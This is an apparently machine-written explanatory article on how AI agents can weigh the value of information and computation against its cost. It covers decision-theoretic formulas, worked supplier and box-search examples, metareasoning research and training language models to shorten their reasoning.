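# How AI agents can weigh the value of information against its cost

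## What a piece of information is worth

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out if they learn something first. Statisticians and economists developed the concept around the middle of the twentieth century to help people decide whether another sample or survey was worth paying for. AI agents now have to make the same kind of decision, often many times in one task.

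A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by treating some of the text it writes as requests, known as tool calls, to other programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a code runner. Each program's output is added to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps making more calls, until it commits to an answer, a purchase or a change to somebody's files. Calls before that point can improve the final choice, but they cost money, take time, may reveal things about the user, and occasionally do damage. *ToolGate* (2026), which deals with agents that work on images, states that an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in final performance exceeds the cost.

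### The definition

Suppose an agent must choose one of several actions, and how well each turns out depends on a state of the world that the agent does not know. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, and its probabilities before any further observation are its prior. A utility measures how good each action is in each state, on a common scale such as money. The expected utility of an action *a*, written EU(a), is the sum of its utilities across the states, each weighted by the probability of that state. If the agent acts now, the highest expected utility it can get is max EU(a).

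Now let the agent make an observation first, with possible results *y*. After seeing a result it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, so each action has a new expected utility, EU(a | y), and the agent takes whichever action is now best. Since it cannot know beforehand which result will come up, it weights each one by its probability P(y):

Value of information = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

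The sum is over the results, and each maximum is over the actions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language-model agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question or proceed with the task.

The first maximum is inside the sum because the agent chooses after seeing the result and may choose differently for different results. An observation has value only if it might change the agent's choice. If the maximum were outside the sum, the agent would have to commit to one action before looking. The expected utility of that action, averaged over the possible results, is the same as it was before the observation, so the formula would always return zero.

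### Two suppliers

An agent has to order from one of two suppliers. Ordering from supplier A has a utility of 100 if A is good and −50 if it is not, and the agent's prior probability that A is good is 0.7. Ordering from supplier B has a utility of 40 for certain. The expected utility of ordering from A is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, so without further information the agent orders from A.

Perfect information would tell the agent for certain whether A is good. With probability 0.7 the agent would learn that A is good and earn 100, and with probability 0.3 it would learn that A is bad, switch to B and earn 40. The average is 82, so perfect information is worth 82 − 55 = 27. No other observation about whether A is good can be worth more, so the agent can turn down any check on A that costs more than 27 without asking how accurate it is.

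Real checks are imperfect. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, whether A is good or bad. A passes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. After a pass, the probability that A is good rises to 0.63 / 0.66, about 0.95, and ordering from A has an expected utility of about 93.2. After a fail, the probability drops to 0.07 / 0.34, about 0.21, and A's expected utility is about −19, so the agent switches to B, which has a utility of 40. The expected utility with the test is 0.66 × 93.2 + 0.34 × 40 = 75.1, so the test is worth 75.1 − 55 = 20.1.

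The value comes only from cases where the result changes the agent's order, so adding up those cases gives the same number. A pass changes nothing, since the agent was going to order from A anyway. In 27% of cases, A is bad and fails, and switching to B saves the agent 90. In 7% of cases, A is good but fails by mistake, and switching loses the agent 60. The value is therefore 0.27 × 90 − 0.07 × 60 = 20.1.

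A is the better choice when its expected utility, 150p − 50, exceeds 40, which happens when p, the probability that it is good, is above 0.6. A test is therefore worth nothing if p stays above 0.6 whatever the result. For example, if a test is right only 60% of the time, a pass moves p to about 0.78 and a fail moves it to about 0.61, so the agent orders from A in both cases. But if two such tests have independent errors, a double fail brings p down to about 0.51, and the chance to switch away from A in that case makes the pair worth 3. So values of information do not simply add up, and an agent that judges each observation as if it had to act straight afterwards will sometimes miss a worthwhile pair.

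The prior matters as much as the accuracy of the test. With the payoffs held fixed, the values come out as follows.

| Prior that A is good | Best choice now | Value of perfect information | Value of the 90% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B (40) | 18 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | B (40) | 30 | 22.5 |
| 0.6 | A or B (40) | 36 | 28.8 |
| 0.7 | A (55) | 27 | 20.1 |
| 0.9 | A (85) | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | A (92.5) | 4.5 | 0 |

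Information is worth most at a probability of 0.6, where the agent is indifferent between the suppliers, rather than at 0.5, where it is most uncertain about A.

### Information gain is a different quantity

One way to measure an observation is by how much uncertainty it removes. In information theory, the unit is the bit, and learning the outcome of a fair coin toss removes one bit. The expected fall in uncertainty from an observation is called its information gain. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed information gain as a criterion for judging experiments, but according to *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026), he did not originally mean it as a measure of utility within a decision problem.

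Information that carries more bits can be worth less. If A will stamp the order with one of 1,024 equally likely serial numbers, learning the number in advance yields ten bits and is worth nothing, while the 90% test yields about 0.46 bits and is worth 20.1. Counting only information about the relevant question, here whether A is good, excludes the serial number, but even relevant information can be worth nothing. Suppose 30% of good suppliers hold a certain certificate and no bad supplier does. Checking for it yields about 0.12 bits about A's quality, and 21% of the time it proves that A is good. The check is still worth nothing, because without the certificate p only falls to 0.62 and the agent orders from A anyway.

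*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that information gain equals the value of information when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. For other tasks, choosing the observation with the highest information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. However, when losses are bounded, an observation that carries little information about whatever determines the loss cannot be worth much.

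Information gain doesn't reflect the stakes of a decision. If every payoff in the supplier example were ten times larger, the 90% test would be worth 201, but its information gain would still be 0.46 bits. An agent that checks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat the larger order and the original alike. Dong and colleagues make this objection to confidence thresholds, and add that somebody has to retune the threshold for every task and every level of cost.

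### Free information

No value in the table is negative. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that this always holds for an ideal agent. If an observation is free, looking before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once.

To prove this, write f(a, y) for P(y) × EU(a | y), the share of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is y. Summing f(a, y) over all results gives EU(a). An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all results, so its expected utility is max Σ f(a, y). An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result, so its expected utility is Σ max f(a, y). The second number cannot be smaller, because the agent that looks could still pick the same action for every result. It is strictly larger unless one action is best under every result that might occur. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't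 Look Now*, compare this to a government that chooses tax rates. If it can set the best regime for each of the fifty US states, total income is at least as high as under the best single regime.

Still, looking does not always help. In 7% of cases the supplier test makes the agent abandon a good supplier, even though it is true that A failed. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, stresses that true evidence can mislead and that the theorem holds only in expectation, with misleading results weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.

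Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence, if a probability based on only part of it is equally correct as a statement of logic. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer back well before Good, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The practical tradition is usually said to begin with two works. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) turned the theory into techniques for the economics of sampling, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. Recent work on language models still starts from Howard's paper. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), on how to pick a model for each query,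 cites it as an early formal statement of the choice between learning more and using what one already knows.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one observation as more informative than another if, in any decision problem, it makes attainable every pattern of expected losses that the other does. This holds, for example, when the second observation is the first with noise added. The more informative observation is worth at least as much to every decision-maker. Most pairs of observations cannot be ranked this way, so which is worth more depends on the decision.

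### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem covers only free observations. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that an observation requires no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that pays for each search or keeps a user waiting.

The observation must also leave the world unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago. Software agents can make the same mistake, for example by running a script to find out what it deletes.

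The theorem also requires that nobody react to the test. Suppose supplier A finds out about the test and raises its price by 40 before the agent orders, so that ordering from A is now worth 60 if A is good and −90 if A is bad. The agent orders from A after a pass and from B after a fail, and its expected utility is 48.7, whereas it would have been 55 without the test, even though the test was free. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the condition as a requirement that actions do not alter the probabilities of the states, which can fail in games between players. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the classical concept to cases where an experiment changes what competitors do.

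The last assumption is that the agent will update soundly and then choose the best action, and is certain beforehand that it will do both. Skyrms mentions two agents who break this assumption and should not want the information. One is a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.

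Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler case, in which a clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance tells you the position only to within one step either side. You are offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the "even" bet and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy "odd" and lose. You can work this out in advance, so you should prefer not to look. The case assumes that you can't tell exactly what your own evidence is, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. Pettigrew states the condition that rules the case out, which is that what the agent learns must be true and exactly one of the things it might learn must hold in any given state.

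Wheeler reports the standard defence of the theorem, which is that its supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is counted the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. The defence works well for the supplier who raises his price, but it seems strained for the clock, where the loss comes from how the agent responds to what it sees. Language models are open to this second kind of loss, since nothing guarantees that they update by Bayes' rule. Dong and colleagues obtain the revised probabilities by adding an imagined answer to the conversation and prompting the model to estimate again, so whether the new probabilities are consistent with the old ones has to be tested.

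The theorem also depends on Savage's version of decision theory. It fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Skyrms points out that a follower of the evidential theory would refuse a free peek into the closed box, because after peeking she would take both whatever she saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box is empty.

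### Subtracting the costs

For real agents observations are seldom free, and the useful quantity is what remains after the costs:

Net value = value of information − (money + time + privacy + risk)

Money covers fees and the computing bill. Time covers delay and, if the observation is a question to the user, the user's attention. Privacy is the harm from what a query reveals to whoever receives it, and risk is the expected damage from the act of observing. If the 90% test has a fee of 8, a delay valued at 3, a disclosure valued at 2 and a 1% chance of a mishap that does 200 in damage, the total is 15 and the net value is 5.1, so the agent should run the test. If the fee were 14, the net value would be negative and the agent should order from A at once. When the agent is deciding whether to think longer instead of whether to make an outside observation, the same subtraction gives the value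 of computation.

The costs have to be in the same units as the payoffs. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* lists this requirement among the practical difficulties of the approach. Fees are easy to convert, unlike the harm from a leaked diagnosis.

Ranking observations by value minus cost can also give a different order from ranking them by value divided by cost. If the pair of 60% tests from earlier cost 0.5 in total, it would be worth six times its cost and net 2.5, while the 90% test is worth about 1.3 times its cost and nets 5.1. An agent that can choose only one of these options should choose the 90% test, because it nets more. Tuisov accepts that dividing value by cost can be a useful shortcut but shows that it is not optimal in general. A hard budget changes the problem, because the agent then has to compare each observation with the other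 possible uses of that budget.

To use the equation, an agent must know its options, the value of each one in each state, and the costs. It also needs a prior and an estimate of how often the observation would give each result in each state. Some of this information concerns the tool rather than the task. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates whether a model needs help, which depends only on the model and the task, from how much a given tool would help, which also depends on the tool. The estimates are also hard to check afterwards, because a single run shows only what happened either with the call or without it.

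Most of these inputs are probabilities, so they are useful only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that claims it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose that suppliers like A are good 70% of the time but the agent puts the figure at 95%. The agent then calculates that the 90% test is worth nothing, as the last row of the table shows, because A would look like the better choice even after a fail. It skips a test that was worth 20.1, even though its arithmetic is correct. Such overconfidence is hard for the agent to notice because it leads the agent to skip the check that would have exposed the error.

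An agent can also behave as if it weighed net value without ever calculating it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards the actions that earned more. If the reward is the quality of the result minus the cost of the calls, training favours calls that improve the result by more than they cost, at least on tasks like those in training. Dong and colleagues object that the method is often tied to one task and needs a carefully designed simulated environment. If the reward counts only correct answers, calls have no cost, so an ideal agent has no reason to stop looking for information.

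## Deciding how long to think before acting

A chess player who can already see the whole board may still find the best move by thinking for ten minutes. Thinking can therefore count as a kind of observation, and the main resource it uses is time. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop thinking and act.

An ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing by thinking, because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent has to give probabilities to the possible outcomes of its own calculation, as it would for a test. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) shows that the value of computational information is then a special case of the value of information. In one example, a decision-maker has to say whether a number is prime and could first learn that a certain algorithm is always correct, or that it always runs quickly. The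 value of learning either fact depends on how good the decision-maker's best current algorithm is.

The idea is nearly as old as Howard's paper on information value. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Matheson applied Howard's theory to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess the same year. Several groups in artificial intelligence took it up in the 1980s. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined an "expected value of computation" and applied it to a high-stakes medical problem.

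### The value of computation

The standard treatment is Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises it, the agent always has a default, which is the action that looks best so far, and computation is useful only if it replaces the default with something better:

Value of computation = expected (utility of the action chosen after thinking − utility of the default) − cost of the time

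Both utilities are based on what the agent will believe after the computation. If the computation shows that the default is worth 9 instead of 5, the agent gains nothing from it, because it was going to take the default anyway.

The agent therefore keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then takes the default action. It may stop because the remaining computations would help too little to justify the time they take, or because none of them could change its choice.

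Separating the benefit from the time cost is a simplification that assumes the cost depends only on how long the computation lasts, not on which action the agent takes. This assumption would be wrong for a traveller comparing a flight whose price is rising with a train whose fare is fixed, because the delay would raise the price only if the traveller chose the flight.

Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the agent could calculate which. B's expected utility is 4, so without calculating, the agent takes A. If the calculation shows that B is worth 7, the agent switches and gains 2; otherwise it keeps A and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1, before accounting for the time taken. If the calculation takes ten seconds and each second of delay lowers utility by 0.06, the value of computation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the agent should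 think. If each second lowers utility by 0.12, the value is −0.2 and the agent should take A at once.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The full definition of the value of a computation includes everything the agent might compute afterwards, which is hard to work out. Russell and Wefald therefore used a one-step rule, which judges each computation as if the agent had to act right after it.

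Let A be worth 5 again, and let B be worth 2 + 2X + 2Y, where X and Y are the results of two separate calculations and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. B's expected utility is 4, so A is the default. If the agent learns that X is 1, B's expected utility rises to 5, which only ties with A. If X is 0, it falls to 3. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so learning X alone is worth nothing, and the same is true of Y. But if the agent learns both, there is a one in four chance that B turns out to be worth 6, and switching to B then gains 1. Learning both is therefore worth 0.25.

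If each calculation costs 0.1, the one-step rule gives either calculation a net value of −0.1, so the agent stops. Doing both would net 0.05. The best plan is to work out X first, take A if X is 0, because B can then be worth at most 4, and work out Y only if X is 1. This plan takes 1.5 calculations on average, costs 0.15 and nets 0.10. It has the same structure as the supplier tests that were worthless alone but useful as a pair.

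*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a more realistic case. A tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager uses slow weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20, so the manager should evacuate whenever the probability of severe damage is above 5%. In the model, this probability starts at 10%, and one reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, where the manager is indifferent. A single simulation of a city is therefore worth nothing. A second reassuring result lowers the probability to 3.3%, so the manager should call off the evacuation, and the two simulations together are worth 0.285.

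Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when returns diminish, that is, when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. When returns don't diminish, the rule makes an agent think too little. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general". Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello still used the assumption, and it soundly beat alpha-beta search, the classical method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

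### Thinking as a decision process

Hay and colleagues gave the problem its modern form by describing thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state. Here the states are the agent's beliefs, as fixed by the results of its computations so far. In each state the agent can perform another computation, at a cost of *c*, or stop, in which case its reward is the expected utility of the action that now looks best. A policy for thinking that performs N computations before it stops is therefore worth

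Expected (utility of the best action on stopping − c × N)

It follows that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the example with X and Y, this limit is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5, and the best policy performs 1.5 computations on average.

The cost of a sensible agent's deliberation does not exceed what the decision is worth on average, but it can in individual cases. In Hay and colleagues' counterexample, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. At a cost of 0.005 per simulation, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. That takes 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no upper limit, because successes and failures can keep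 cancelling out. About once in 650 decisions, the agent runs at least 18 simulations, at a total cost of 0.09 or more, although knowing the true success rate was worth only 0.083 at the start. Continuing that long is not a mistake, because the cost of earlier simulations is irrelevant to whether the next one is worthwhile.

They also show that whenever the one-step rule performs a computation, the best policy would perform one too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. If the rule would stop now and in every state the agent could still reach, stopping is correct. In the example with X and Y, the rule stops at the start but would continue if X had already come out as 1, since Y would then be worth 0.5. An agent that checked the states it could still reach would therefore know that stopping might be premature.

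Under an intermediate rule, which Hay and colleagues call "blinkered", the agent considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. This solves the example with X and Y, because both calculations are about B. The blinkered rule clearly beat every other rule they tried in simulated choices among 25 options. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because the agent soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

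They also tested a related method on Go, on a small 9×9 board. The opponent, UCT, picks which moves to simulate with a formula from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and every trial wins or loses real money. Simulated moves lose nothing, so the formula gives too few simulations to moves that look bad at first. It also has no rule for when to stop. The new method chose the first move of each simulation using estimates of the value of information, stopped when those estimates were low, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. It won 64% of games when each side had 10,000 simulations per move.

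### Learning when to think

Finding the exact best policy for how long to think is usually harder than making the original decision. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), recent studies have mostly used approximations or been limited to small problems. The paper extends exact methods to larger problems.

Callaway and colleagues had a program learn from practice to approximate the value of a computation. Before costs, this value must lie between the computation's one-step value and the value of perfect information, so the program estimates it as a weighted average of those two and a third term, the value of perfect information about only the facts that the computation bears on. The program then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. This leaves three numbers to learn, which the program finds by trying out settings on practice problems. In the example with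 X and Y, the one-step value is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. If the cost multiple is 1, the program will start thinking when the weight on perfect information is more than 0.4.

The method was tested on choosing among two to five uncertain options and on planning a path through a branching tree of rewards. Scores are rewards minus the cost of thinking, given per step for the planning task.

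| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| Learned approximation | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Thinking as long as possible did far worse than thinking too little, at least over the range of costs tested. A general-purpose neural network that learned the first task by reinforcement learning scored only 0.58, despite much more training. The learned approximation had an advantage because its designers had already specified which quantities matter.

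Choosing what to think about also takes time, and Callaway and colleagues counted that time in the tornado problem. The manager had 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds. Even when they allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, the manager lost at most one simulation and made better decisions than by spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. They did not count training time, reasoning that a manager would train the program once, in advance, and reuse it.

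### The regress objection

Some agents cannot choose their next computation in milliseconds. In the example with X and Y, the best plan nets 0.10 more than taking A at once. If finding that plan costs more than 0.10, the agent would do better to take A at once. But to know this, it would have to work out what the search would cost and gain, which also takes thinking.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use this to object to metareasoning as a theory of limited agents. Under metareasoning, an agent that finds it too hard to maximise utility should instead maximise utility minus the cost of thinking. But this second problem is typically harder, and solving it has a cost that the agent has left out. Adding a further level to account for that cost creates another cost, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the regress problem, and Thorstad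 (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, tries to solve it together with a second puzzle.

In practice, an agent can end the regress at some level by using a fixed rule that takes little computation, as the tornado program does. It is still unclear what makes one such rule better than another, if not a further calculation by the agent.

### Judging whole programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian shift the theory to evaluating programs. They start from a particular machine M, the set of programs it can run, and a set of environments E, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program *l* on M in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no program that M can run has a higher V.

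Time passes in the environment while the program runs, including during any metareasoning, and this affects V. A program that deliberates at length about whether to deliberate will score badly if time is short. The regress doesn't begin, because the agent only has to run the program and never has to establish that its own way of thinking is the best one. Thorstad discusses a similar strategy in philosophy, the "way of indirection", which judges behaviour by whether the deliberation behind it was rational.

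Some program can always meet the standard of bounded optimality. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others. Perfect rationality is not always achievable. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on time.

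Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail by reading zip codes. It can choose from several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run the most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run the network whose accuracy minus its total time penalty is highest. In reality, letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the machine has to act on the best answer it has when the next one comes.

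When the deadline is uncertain, running several networks in turn can work better than running one. Suppose a machine must sort each letter before the next one arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next ten seconds. One network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and another takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. Either network alone sorts 54% of letters correctly, because the fast one is less accurate and the slow one often runs out of time. Running the fast one and then the slow one gives a first answer after 1 second and a better one after 5. The next letter arrives between the two answers 40% of the time and after both 50% of the time, so this sorts 0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 69% of letters correctly.

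Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence and tested it in a simulation with 40 networks. The best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware when letters arrived at about six a minute, the rate at which the sorter performed best. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

Exact bounded optimality is rarely achievable for anything more complicated, so they define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case performance is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They then build a program that meets this standard without being designed for a particular kind of time pressure. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another.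 Suppose a rival program produces its answer at time *t*. The first deadline at or after *t* is less than 2*t*, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore has an answer at least as good by time *t*. It still needs a signal that time is up, or a target quality at which to stop.

The definition of bounded optimality answers the regress objection, but the designer, or a training process that uses resources of its own, still has to find the optimal program. Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Which program is optimal also depends on the chosen environments. For example, a mail sorter that is optimal at six letters a minute may not be optimal at twenty.

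### Deliberation that gets interrupted

Ortega and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the regress. They think an agent can never fully account for its own resources for thinking, so a theory should not require it to. Their agent simply tries to maximise utility until its resources run out, at a moment it could not foresee, and then acts on what it has. To an outside observer, the agent appears to have deliberately traded utility against the cost of thinking.

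To make this precise, they describe the agent by the probabilities with which it would choose each option before deliberating, Q(x), and after, P(x). Deliberation costs more the further it moves P away from Q, and the agent's choices maximise

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility, and the second is the information needed to turn Q into P. α stands for the agent's resources. When α is close to zero, the agent chooses almost as it would have without thinking, and as α grows, the agent gets closer to being a perfect maximiser. If A is worth 5, B is worth 4 and the agent has no initial leaning, then with natural logarithms it chooses A 73% of the time when α is 1 and 99% of the time when α is 5.

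One attraction is that a simple procedure can make such choices. The agent draws options at random from Q and accepts or rejects each one at random, with a higher chance of accepting those with high utility. In a simulation with a million options, the number the agent had to inspect depended on α and on how common good options were. Adding more options in the same proportions would not have increased that number, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check every option.

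The drawback is that the theory uses a single number to represent every limit on the agent, whether time, memory or energy. It describes well how choices get worse when resources are short, but it gives little help in deciding which calculation to do next. Ortega and colleagues accept metareasoning as a useful technique but reject it as the definition of what a limited agent ought to do. Russell and Subramanian also reject that definition.

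### Language models that pay for their reasoning

Language models often do better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought. These steps are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generating each token takes time and computing power. A model that reasons at equal length about every question wastes both on the easy ones.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to train models with the value of computation. Their reward for a chain of thought is

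log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. The model supplies both probabilities, so the method needs no separate program to grade the reasoning. But the formula requires the correct answer, so it can score reasoning only during training. The model has to learn from these scores to predict when reasoning will help.

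The model wrote four chains of thought for each of 4,096 training questions on grade-school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logical deduction. De Sabbata and colleagues discarded the chains that scored below the average for their question, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for five rounds. A chain with a negative score could survive if the others for that question were worse.

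The experiments used two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The most informative baseline is STaR, which similarly trains a model on its own reasoning but selects reasoning chains only by whether they reach the correct answer. The experiments also tested the original models, with worked examples in the input but no further training, and Meta's own instruction-following versions. Accuracy is on a rescaled measure, and token counts are the average number written per question.

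| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B tokens | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Chain of thought from examples | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |
| Meta's instruction-following version | 53.2% | 259 | 60.9% | 270 |

Compared with STaR, the new reward cut reasoning tokens by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one. Accuracy rose slightly, but the margins of error overlap, so the safer reading is that it held steady.

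A model can save tokens by shortening all its reasoning equally, regardless of how hard each question is. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues compared easy and hard questions, counting a question as easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR, so it had become better at matching the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. For the larger model, the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%. It had learned to reason more briefly, but the length of its reasoning varied with difficulty no more than under STaR. For Meta's instruction-following versions, the difference was 1% or less.

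On a broad knowledge test that was not part of the training, both models still wrote about 30% fewer tokens than under STaR. The smaller model scored higher than under STaR (29.5% against 27.0%), but the larger one scored lower (36.4% against 40.2%). The larger model's drop may be chance, since the margins of error overlap here too. It may also be that the model learned how much thinking is worthwhile on four kinds of question and then applied the same habits to questions that needed more.

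These were small models, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train much larger ones to reason at length. De Sabbata and colleagues describe several attempts from 2025 to limit this reasoning. Arora and Zanette shortened such models' reasoning on mathematics by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. Other methods, including one in Anthropic's Claude 3.7, let the user set a limit on thinking. This leaves the metareasoning to the user, who often can't tell in advance how hard a question is.

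How a model starts reasoning may also matter more than how long it reasons. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, discuss a finding that models that commit early to a poor approach seldom recover, which reduces accuracy by roughly 20%. If so, generating more tokens along the same line of thought has a low value of computation, even when the answer is wrong and the question is important. They propose that a model should assess a task's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts reasoning, but they have not yet tested this design. A length penalty can teach a model to abandon a hopeless approach sooner, but only if some of the reasoning chains it samples in training do so.

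## Paying to check before committing: boxes, lookups and file tests

An agent choosing among several options can often pay to inspect them before it commits. It then has to decide which to inspect first and when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a basic version of this problem in the 1970s. Researchers have recently used variants of it to route queries between AI models and to test whether a language model can weigh the cost of a check.

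### Weitzman's boxes

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize, and she knows its possible values, their probabilities and the price of opening the box. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps only the best prize she has found. The prizes are independent, so opening one box tells her nothing about the others, and she can't take a prize from an unopened box.

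Pandora could find the best plan by working backwards from every situation that might arise, but with many boxes there are far too many situations. Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation price or index. If X is the prize and *c* is the price of opening the box, the index *z* is the solution of

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where E stands for the expected value. The left-hand side is the average improvement from opening the box when Pandora already holds a prize worth *z*. The index is therefore the prize in hand at which opening the box is only just worth its price. Pandora should always open the box with the highest index next, and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds every remaining index.

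Suppose box 1 costs 6 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Its index z solves 0.3 × (100 − z) = 6, so z = 80. Box 2 costs 4 to open and contains 60 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Its index solves 0.8 × (60 − z) = 4, so z = 55.

Pandora should start with box 1, even though opening it alone nets only 24 on average and opening box 2 alone nets 44. If she finds 100 in box 1 she stops, and otherwise she opens box 2, so this plan yields an average of 24 + 0.7 × 44 = 54.8. If she starts with box 2, she will open box 1 whatever she finds, since even a prize of 60 is below box 1's cutoff of 80, and this plan yields an average of 53.6. Both plans lead to the same final prize, but the first is better by 1.2 on average because she avoids paying for box 2 in the 30% of cases where box 1 contains 100.

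In Weitzman's example, a company could develop two technologies but would use only one. The safe one is worth 55.5 if it is the only one developed, and the long shot only 19.7. Yet starting with the long shot yields 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one.

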